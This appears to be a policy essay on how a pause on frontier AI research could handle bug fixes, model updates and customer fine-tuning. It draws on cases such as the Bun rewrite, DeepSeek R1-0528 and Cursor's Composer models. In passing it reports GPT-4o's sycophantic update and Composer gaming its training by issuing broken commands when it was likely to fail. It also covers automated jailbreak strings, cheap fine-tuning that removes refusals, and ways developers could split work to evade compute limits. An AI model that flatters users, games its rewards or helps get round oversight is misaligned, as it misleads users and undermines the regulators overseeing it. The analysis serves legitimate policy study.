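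Governments might allow AI-written repairs only from older models, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow older models to stay in use. This would somewhat reduce the quality of repairs. One of the Claude Code bugs from March 2026 made the agent forget its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug got past several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and Opus 4.7 needed access to the related code to find it, but it suggests that limiting maintenance to older models would let some faults through.

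A company that relies on its best model for repairs also risks losing access to it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the engineering writer Gergely describes meeting an engineer whose main tool, Claude Fable, was unavailable because of US export controls. A government that withdrew a model for safety reasons could also remove a tool that companies rely on to maintain other software.

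Scher suggests having an AI system check what all production and research code does at companies such as OpenAI, whoever wrote it. The system would flag anything that looked like restricted research, without showing inspectors the rest. This could take only minutes, so it would suit urgent patches. But it would require an AI reviewer that nobody could trick and that would not sabotage the process, and foreign inspectors would need proof that the company had run every change through it.

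### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. He switched, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), because releasing memory by hand kept leading to crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind before the program can run.

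The original was 535,496 lines long. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, tried the method on three files, and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, two others saw only the result and looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. Early on, the copies undid each other's work by using the same version-control commands, so Sumner rewrote their instructions. The new version passed Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, and Sumner didn't delete or skip any tests. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, roughly the price of five H100 chips in 2025.

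Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and that they could not have fixed bugs or security flaws during that time. Sumner works for Anthropic and so is not an independent source, but others can check part of the account. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer in July and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new version.

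Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, disputes some of the credit. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits having doubted that the technology could do it, but asks why, if the tests were good enough to validate a million new lines, they had let through so many bugs in the old ones. Kelley also argues that the main way to get rid of bugs is to spend engineers' time on them, and that Bun's team had not spent enough.

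The tests missed 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, Claude copied a line that did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the work was no longer done for users, although the versions that developers tested behaved correctly. This is the same kind of mistake as vLLM's security check that did not run in optimised mode. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. After 2,000 builds of a test project, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

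By the definitions above, the port was mostly a very large bug fix, since Bun does the same things as before and crashes less. It was also partly a security measure, because attackers often exploit memory errors, and a small upgrade, because Bun became 2–5% faster and Claude Code started about 10% sooner on Linux. Kelley points out that the speed-up came from an optimisation that Zig had long supported, so in principle Sumner could have released either the bug fix or the speed-up without the other.

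A ban on AI-written code would have prevented all of it. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same bugs one at a time forever. Kelley thinks people would have fixed them through patient work. They disagree about what a company would do without AI coding tools, and a pause would test that on a lot of software at once.

The same method could be dangerous elsewhere. Somebody could use it to rewrite a serving program such as vLLM and call the result maintenance, since the new program would run the same models and pass the same tests. If it also ran them in half the time, every AI researcher running on those chips would work faster. A company that kept 64 agents translating, criticising and correcting code for 11 days would also learn a good deal about organising agents for research. An exemption for AI-written repairs would therefore need to limit how much faster the repaired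 program could be, as well as require that it do the same job.

A regulator could check the second requirement for Bun by running the old tests on the new program, whoever had written it. Language models have no comparable test suite. Nobody can list a million correct behaviours for Claude, and Anthropic's own tests did not detect when its answers got worse in 2025 and again in 2026. Comparing a program before and after a repair can settle most disputes about the software around a model, but far fewer about changes to its weights.

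## Updates that improve a released model

Developers can make a released model much more capable without pre-training a new one. They do this through version updates, which usually change the weights and often keep the model's name. A pause that treated every version update as maintenance would therefore allow a large part of AI progress to continue. The size of that part depends on how much each update method can improve an old model and how much computing it needs.

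### Ways to improve a model after pre-training

One method is further reinforcement learning, which Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, uses to train its Composer coding models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how an AI agent creates some of the practice tasks by deleting one feature from a working program that has many tests, without breaking the rest. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests score its attempts. Composer 2.5 practised on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version.

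Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Training could then turn a problem that the model solves once in ten tries into one that it solves nine times in ten, but a problem it never solves would remain unsolved. This would limit how much updates could improve an old model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) offers evidence against this view. Both the average score of Composer's attempts and the score of the best of several attempts at each task rose throughout training, which suggests that the model was also learning to solve new problems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a problem that the old model solved once in a thousand tries would look unsolvable in a test that allowed only a few.

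Developers can also improve a released model by distilling a stronger one into it. AI companies often have a stronger model than the one they sell, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring of 2026. During a pause, a company in that position could use its unreleased model to train the released one without inventing anything.

A model can also be its own teacher. When Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a short reminder listing the real tools and recorded how this changed the model's probabilities for its next words. Cursor then trained the model towards those probabilities so that it would make the better choice without the reminder. A developer could use the same method to repair a coding agent that formats one command in a hundred incorrectly.

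Better scaffolding can raise performance without changing the weights. For instance, a coding agent on a long job runs out of room for its history and has to replace it with a summary. A developer can prompt the model for the summary, which is scaffolding, or train it to write good ones. Cursor tried both and found that the trained summaries were shorter and led to fewer errors. Some improvements can therefore be made in either the scaffolding or the weights, and a rule that restricted only the weights would push developers towards scaffolding.

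### How much extra training an update is worth

Gains on a mathematics test and a programming test are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C is then improved at low cost, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated amount of training computing an unimproved model would need to reach the same score.

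For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved the model at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Improvement | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
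|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 times on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 times on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding (a system called LATS) | More than 10 times on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 times on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
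| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 times on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements they studied raised performance by as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and that fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training run. They took their scores from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They also could not tell how much a developer would gain by combining many improvements. Most of the improvements helped only with particular kinds of task, whereas more pre-training helps with almost all tasks.

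Later measurements are fewer but support the same conclusion. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined o1, the first model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. The curve implied that GPT-4o, probably o1's starting point, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of ten times, within a range from one to a hundred. Roughly half of Claude's gain came from training, and the rest came from letting the model think for longer. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

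These reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they started from, yet their performance rose as if training compute had grown about tenfold. A regulator who simply added up training compute would have recorded only the smaller increase. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a still looser count, which would include fine-tuning in a model's total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that threshold because fine-tuning in their data produced a statistically significant gain, of about 2%, at roughly that point. Their examples were older models fine-tuned on instructions or mathematics problems, before reasoning training became common.

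Estimates of the yearly pace are rougher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pre-training are worth a threefold increase in compute each year. If that rate continued through a two-year halt to pre-training, models would improve as if their compute had grown ninefold. Most of the methods behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023, so the trend has a short history, and nobody knows whether it would last without new base models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes gains from pre-training as well as post-training, so it overstates what updates alone could do.

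OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### DeepSeek's "minor version upgrade"

On 28 May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced R1, the reasoning model that had made it famous that January, with a version called R1-0528. DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, calls the change a "minor version upgrade". But Yicai Global's *DeepSeek's Updated R1 AI Model Rivals OpenAI o3 in Coding Capabilities* reports that developers who tried the new version found the change far from insignificant, and the scores on the model card support their view.

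| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics contest | 41.7% | 79.4% |
| AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions set by experts | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Aider Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 57.6% |
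| Codeforces, a programming contest rating | 1530 | 1930 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad academic knowledge | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 27.8% |

On the Codeforces scale, a contestant rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten times in eleven, so the new version would usually have beaten the old one.

DeepSeek improved R1 without a new base model. NVIDIA's model card, *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), lists the base as DeepSeek-V3, released the previous December. Liu and Jia (2025), in *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*, attribute the gains to a large increase in post-training compute. The card also mentions better post-training algorithms but gives no compute figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update would have stayed within a limit on retraining.

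Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, which rose from about 12,000 tokens per AIME question in the old version to about 23,000 in R1-0528. Post-training had changed how the model approached problems, so it reasoned for longer without being instructed to. Scores on factual knowledge barely moved or fell slightly, because a base model learns facts mostly in pre-training and practice at reasoning adds few new ones. An update of this kind can therefore make an old model much better at math or programming while leaving its general knowledge about the same.

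On the same day, DeepSeek trained an eight-billion-weight base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the written reasoning of the new version, R1-0528. The resulting model scored 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76.0% for Alibaba's own version of the small model and 85.7% for a Qwen model almost thirty times its size. The small model matched the large one only in mathematics, though DeepSeek presented it as a match. It scored ten points lower on graduate-level science and six points lower on programming.

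Customers got the new R1 automatically when DeepSeek updated its app, website and programming interface. Within hours, the technology company Tencent was running it in one of its own products. A pause that relied on developers to say which updates were minor would have allowed this one.

### Three models from one base

Cursor's Composer models show how much repeated updates can improve a single base model. Cursor built both Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer* page gives the later scores.

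| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, jobs done through a computer's command line | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, fixing bugs in several programming languages | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

Cursor measured the Kimi and Composer 2 scores with its own scaffolding and had an interest in a good result, but an outside comparison also placed its Composer 2.5 model near the top. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The strongest agents from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 67 and 65, at much higher prices.

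Updates like these take a lot of compute, unlike most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied. Cursor reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into training after the base model, which is more than five times what the base model took. If the base model, Kimi K2.5, needed about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, the extra training came to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 170 times the draft treaty's ceiling for retraining an old model. A limit on compute would therefore have stopped Composer 2.5, or at least forced Cursor to find a way to make it with far less compute, but it would not have stopped the small fine-tuning runs of 2023.

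### The same weights in better software

Cursor's report also shows the effect of scaffolding alone, although Cursor did not design it as a test of this. For several outside models, it lists two scores on the same benchmark, one from Cursor's scaffolding and one published by the model's developer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's scaffolding and 73.0% in Moonshot's published results. The weights were the same, so the difference of almost eight percentage points came from the software and settings around them.

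Composer 2 scored 73.7% on that benchmark after a great deal of training by Cursor, but Moonshot had come within a point of that with the base model, before that training, by using different scaffolding. Training did add something beyond scaffolding on Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 scored 61.7% and Moonshot's published score was only 50.8%. Cursor's scaffolding was not simply worse than Moonshot's, because another Chinese model, GLM-5, did better with it than in its own developer's tests. The published scores may also reflect different settings, so the eight points are a rough guide. They still show that, without changing a model's weights, a company could improve its performance during a pause by as much as a good training run would on some tasks.

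Scaffolding may matter less as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) examines agents that do machine-learning engineering, the work that a research pause is most concerned with. As a hypothesis for future work, it proposes that models need less scaffolding because developers now train them inside agent software, where they learn to plan, recover from a failed step and decide when to stop. Scaffolding used to supply those skills. If this is right, better software will add less to a current agent than it added to the chat models of 2023, and restricting changes to the weights would block a larger share of the possible improvement.

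### An update that OpenAI withdrew

Some updates make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

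OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had combined several changes, each of which looked helpful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The model did well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial preferred it to the old version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, all under the same name.

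If a pause had begun on 26 April, a rule that kept models as they were on its first day would have preserved the flattery, just as it would have preserved Claude's routing bug.

### Restoring, refusing and getting things right

Restoring an old version involves no training. The developer already has the weights, and users have already had access to the model, so a rollback cannot make it more capable than it once was. The main risk is to safety, because an older version lacks any protections the developer added later. But regulators would have little reason to worry that a company was using a rollback to continue research.

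Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights. The developer uses much the same mix of dangerous and harmless requests as for a filter. The aim is to make the model do less, and if its scores on harmless work don't change, the update has hardly advanced anyone's research. The boundary is less clear when developers train a model to stop refusing harmless requests, because this can raise its scores, as loosening a filter can. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Cursor gave GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted all five as failures.

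Training for reliability is different, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can do more. Liu and Jia report DeepSeek's claim that R1-0528 produced 45–50% fewer false statements when it rewrote, summarised or answered questions about a text. DeepSeek could have presented the whole update as a safety measure on that basis, though the same update nearly doubled the model's score on a mathematics contest. Removing sycophancy by retraining would have been a similar case, because a model that stops agreeing with its users' errors is safer and will probably also give more correct answers.

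Work intended to make AI safer has raised capabilities before. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples of people following instructions and on people's preferences between answers, partly to make it more truthful and less offensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions as well as a model trained with more than 3,900 times the compute but without this extra training. On some other language tests the gain was equivalent to more than 130 times the compute, and on many there was no gain. The extra training took about 0.31% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The same share of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level at which the draft treaty starts to require approval.

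A developer could hide almost no capability work in a rollback and only a little in refusal training, where tests on harmless tasks before and after the training should reveal it. For a model that acts as an agent, reliability training is itself capability work, whatever the developer intends.

### The case for freezing the weights

Someone who doubts that officials can make these distinctions may conclude that the only enforceable rule is a ban on any change to a released model's weights. On the first day of the pause, a regulator could record a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its file. Changing even one weight would change the code, so inspectors could detect an update without having to judge what it was for, whether it was minor, or how much it improved the model.

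Fast updates strengthen this argument. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions and can release an improved version as often as every five hours, or more than 1,700 versions a year. Each might differ very little from the last, and no regulator could test them all thoroughly. Limits on compute do not solve the problem either, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

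But running a freeze would take more than checking a fingerprint. Companies round the weights to suit different chips, which changes the file, so they would have to register each rounded copy. A developer could also leave the original file untouched and attach a small set of extra weights, so the rule would have to cover any weights that affected the model's answers. It would still allow changes to scaffolding, which can bring gains like Kimi K2.5's eight points. A matching fingerprint would show only that the public was using the old model. The company could be training another one elsewhere, although it could not sell the result until the pause ended.

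A freeze announced in advance would also give developers a reason to release their strongest version just before it began. The public might then spend the whole pause using models that companies had tested in a hurry. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that companies sometimes rush testing even without a deadline.

The main objection is that a frozen model becomes less safe as attackers find new ways to exploit it. They can study the same weights for years, and each trick they find keeps working. In 2023, Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that a program could search for strings of characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings found on small open models also worked on commercial ones. During a pause, attackers would have AI models to help them search, while defenders could not retrain the models they were protecting.

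Defenders could still update their filters during a freeze, but filters are much worse at correcting a model's own habits than at stopping attacks. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue a broken command whenever it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor discarded attempts with broken commands instead of marking them as failures. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures in later training. A filter could have caught the broken commands, but the model would still not have attempted the task. Similarly, new instructions reduced GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI still replaced the weights.

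The objection is weaker for models whose weights are public. R1's original weights were still available after R1-0528 appeared, so anyone who wanted a version that was easier to attack could keep using it. Retraining protects users only where the developer runs the model and can move everyone to the new version. The objection is strong for closed models and gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. A complete freeze of a few weeks would expose users to little risk, but one of a year or more would probably leave closed models less safe than a freeze that allowed rollbacks and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors could read a collection of such requests and refusals and see what it was meant to teach, but they would find it much harder to tell what a model would learn from thousands of programming tasks.

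## Fine-tuning by customers

A freeze on weights would also stop customers from adapting models to their own work, as an insurer does when it trains a chatbot on its claims letters. Most of these fine-tuning jobs are too small to matter to a research pause. But Cursor made Composer 2 as a customer of a company that hosts other people's models for training, and Composer 2 competes with the best coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An exemption for customers would therefore have to cover jobs like the insurer's but not jobs like Cursor's.

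### What customers can train and who keeps the result

The simplest service is supervised fine-tuning. The customer uploads example requests with the answers it wants, and the provider trains the model to make those answers more likely. The insurer might upload 2,000 claims with the letters its staff wrote. The trained model writes in the firm's style and handles common cases the way the staff do.

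Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where it is easier to judge an answer than to write one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes reinforcement learning in which the customer supplies the requests and a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. In its example, a customer trains o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to answer questionnaires about a fictional company's security. Half of each score depends on choosing the right label, and the other half comes from a second model that compares the explanation with the company's policy document. A few dozen examples can show whether the method helps, and a training file can hold up to 50,000. The model must already succeed at the task some of the time, or the training has nothing to reward.

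When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider keeps the new weights and gives the customer access to a private version over the internet. That version lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. The recommended replacement is GPT-5.5, which has none of the customers' training. If a pause let providers retire old models but banned fine-tuning, customers would lose their adaptations and be unable to recreate them. Governments could avoid this by requiring providers to keep the old base models running, though this would tie up some chips.

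OpenAI is ending customer fine-tuning anyway. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Its only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, was due to shut down in October. In April, Microsoft was still expanding its own service for training o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026).

Other companies sell training on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The startup Thinking Machines runs a training service called Tinker. Its *Tinker* announced that the service was open to everyone and included a trillion-parameter Kimi model. Sacra's investment research note *Tinker becomes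 metered model infrastructure* says customers can download the models they have trained. Once they do, the provider can no longer withdraw the model or change its filters. A customer with enough chips can also download an open model and train it without using any service.

Amazon's Nova Forge service offers customers something closer to pre-training. They start from unfinished versions of Amazon's Nova models, saved at various stages of training, and continue training them on a mix of Amazon's data and their own. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) advertises the service as a way to "build your own frontier models". Customers can also use new Nova models before their general release, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* documentation. An exemption for adapting deployed models would have to specify whether these pre-release and unfinished models count as deployed. If they do, a customer could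 continue pre-training one of them, which a pause would otherwise stop.

### How much compute a job takes

A rough formula gives the size of most fine-tuning jobs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. In many large models, they are only a small part of the total. Kimi K2.5, for instance, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, which gives the six in the formula.

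If a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens (about 75 long books) and goes through the data three times, the training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁷, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips could do this in about twenty minutes. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval starting at 10²² FLOP, about 550 times as much.

To reach 10²² FLOP, the customer would have to train on about 17 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 100,000 long books. Few businesses own that much text. These figures are realistic for a large open model. Kimi K3, which the company Applied Compute trains with reinforcement learning, has about 104 billion active parameters.

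Under this formula, a FLOP limit allows more training tokens for models that activate fewer parameters per token. The larger gpt-oss model activates only 5.1 billion, so a customer could train it on about 330 billion tokens before reaching the same limit. That is nearly twenty times as many tokens as the limit allows for the 100-billion-parameter model.

### Whether practice attempts count

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer knows the number of tokens in advance because they are all in the uploaded file. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the training data itself. Suppose a customer uploads 50,000 requests of 500 tokens each, the model writes sixteen attempts at each request, each attempt is 5,000 tokens long (mostly reasoning), and the whole process runs four times. The job is 25 million tokens if the rule counts only the uploaded file, and 16 billion if it counts only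 what the model writes.

| What the rule counts | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's file only | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training on the model's attempts | 16 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| Training on the attempts and writing them | 16 billion, processed twice | 1.28 × 10²² |

The same job could therefore be far below the approval line, just below it or above it. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run is ambiguous about whether the attempts count. A recital of the EU's AI Act is more helpful, because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. A complete count might also include the compute used for grading, since a second model may have to read and score every attempt.

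Even if a rule counted the practice attempts, inspectors might have trouble finding them. When Cursor trained Composer 2, a hosting company called Fireworks AI ran the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe, separate from the chips that changed the weights. After each training step, the clusters downloaded the changes through ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training site. The changes came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

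On Fireworks' side, this would look much like serving customers. The slower links between chips that the draft treaty would use to prevent training would hardly interfere with this activity. Inspectors would need records from both companies, and some way to match them, to apply the count in the table's last row.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Most customers want a narrow change, such as a consistent tone, a fixed format or answers based on their own documents. OpenAI suggests reinforcement fine-tuning for jobs like making diagnoses from medical guidelines and finding the relevant passages in case law. The model gets better at one job and stays about as good at everything else, so allowing this does little to weaken a pause on AI research. The exception is machine learning work, because a customer could use the same service to train a model for equally narrow jobs like debugging training code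 or choosing experiments.

Cursor wanted to change its base model extensively. When it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it presented the model as its own and did not mention the base. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn identified the base within hours by intercepting the program's traffic, which contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

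That share comes from Cursor, which had reason to stress its own contribution after failing to credit Moonshot. Moonshot's statement supports the general picture but gives no proportions. It refers to Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's technical report also describes further pre-training followed by reinforcement learning.

Test scores also suggest heavy training by Cursor. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. The benchmark probably favours Composer, because Cursor designed it and trained the model in the same software it uses for testing. On one public test, Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Composer 2 without Cursor's training when it ran in Moonshot's own scaffolding. It is fair to say that Cursor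 did most of the training, measured in compute, but a good part of the model's ability came from Moonshot.

If Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's share was roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about half a million times as much as the 10-million-token job, and far above MIRI's ceiling for retraining an existing model. Yet Cursor was an ordinary fine-tuning customer that trained Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks' hosted platform under a commercial agreement. An exemption for customer fine-tuning would have covered Composer 2 unless it limited the size of the job, and even a generous limit would have excluded it.

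### What fine-tuning did to gpt-oss

Customers would be able to fine-tune OpenAI's gpt-oss in any way they liked once its weights were released in August 2025, so OpenAI's researchers first tested how dangerous a malicious customer could make it. They removed the model's refusals and used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on the kind of puzzles used in security competitions.

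The resulting model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model of the time, which the company rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI treated this as a reason to go ahead with the release.

The result is reassuring about ordinary customers, who have less skill and compute than OpenAI, but less reassuring about a pause on AI research. OpenAI tested biology and hacking, where the worry is misuse, and did not try to make gpt-oss a better AI researcher. The company also wanted to publish the model. Seven months later, Cursor took an open base model with about six times as many active parameters, trained it heavily, and came close to the best closed models at programming, which is a large part of AI research. A customer with a good base model and a lot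 of compute can apparently get much further than OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Fine-tuning weakens safeguards more easily than it adds skills. Since 2023 several research groups have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a chatbot's refusals, and that even harmless data can unintentionally weaken them somewhat. The training mostly makes available abilities the model already had. On the 100-billion-parameter model, three passes over a hundred 1,000-token examples would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the amount that needs approval under the MIRI draft.

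A government might try to enforce a pause by having developers train their models to refuse help with frontier AI research. Any customer who could fine-tune such a model might undo that training cheaply, perhaps by accident. Providers of hosted services can screen training data and filter the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI, for example, automatically screens each training file before a job starts. These defences don't work once a customer has downloaded the weights.

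### How capability work could pass through customers

A developer under a research pause could use its customers, deliberately or not, to continue some of the work that the pause had stopped.

It could split the work into many small jobs. A thousand customer jobs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each would stay below MIRI's approval threshold, but together they would use 90 times the ceiling for one retraining run. If every customer starts from the same base, the jobs produce a thousand different models, none much better than the base. The jobs are more useful if each starts from the previous one's weights. Engineers can also average the weights of several models that share a base, though the combined model usually loses some of what each had learned.

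Customers could also use small fine-tuning jobs to test new training methods, since many important innovations in AI took very little compute to develop. Most services limit this by letting customers choose only the data, the grader and a few settings. Tinker is more flexible because its customers write their own training procedure.

A developer may learn even more from the data that customers supply. OpenAI has offered customers special prices for running a fine-tuned model if they share their evaluation and fine-tuning data with the company. A customer's requests and graders are ready-made practice tasks for reinforcement learning, often written by specialists whom the developer doesn't employ. If 2,000 customers each shared 500 tasks, the developer would have a million to use in small permitted runs during the pause or in a large one afterwards. Collecting the data this way would not be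 evasion, since the commercial arrangement already exists. With a closed model, the provider also holds the customer's trained weights, and only its contracts and its own policies prevent it from studying them.

A developer could also set up a subsidiary, or pay a contractor, to open an account and do capability research as a customer. A real customer can also become an affiliate without any such plan, as Cursor did. It released Composer 2, built on Moonshot's base model, in March 2026 and announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI business in April. In May Cursor said the two were training a much larger model from scratch, using their combined data and training techniques. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, which Cursor (2026) presented as an early result of their joint work. Methods that Cursor had developed as a customer were now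 available to a frontier developer. If a pause had exempted Cursor's training in March because Cursor was only a customer, officials would have had to reconsider the exemption by the summer.

A company can borrow from another company's model without copying its weights. In the final phase of training its first model, Inkling, Thinking Machines used data that included output from Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling is not a modified version of Kimi, so a rule about modified models would not cover it.

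A government could close these routes by banning customer fine-tuning, but the ban would most affect the jobs of least concern. It might also make inspection harder, because hosted services record the account, base model and number of tokens for every job. A business that lost access to a service could train an open model on sixteen of its own chips, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Inspectors would probably learn more if the services continued and had to report large jobs, repeated jobs from one account, and accounts linked to a developer.

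### Who answers for a modified model

No law now in force restricts fine-tuning in order to slow AI progress, but two already address whose model it is after a customer has changed it.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, so even small runs count toward the threshold. Developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

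The count works less well when two companies share the training. If company A trains an open model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and company B adds 3 × 10²⁵, the finished model has passed 10²⁶. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing to train the model, and neither company meets that definition. Read literally, the law would then cover the model but have no developer to hold responsible.

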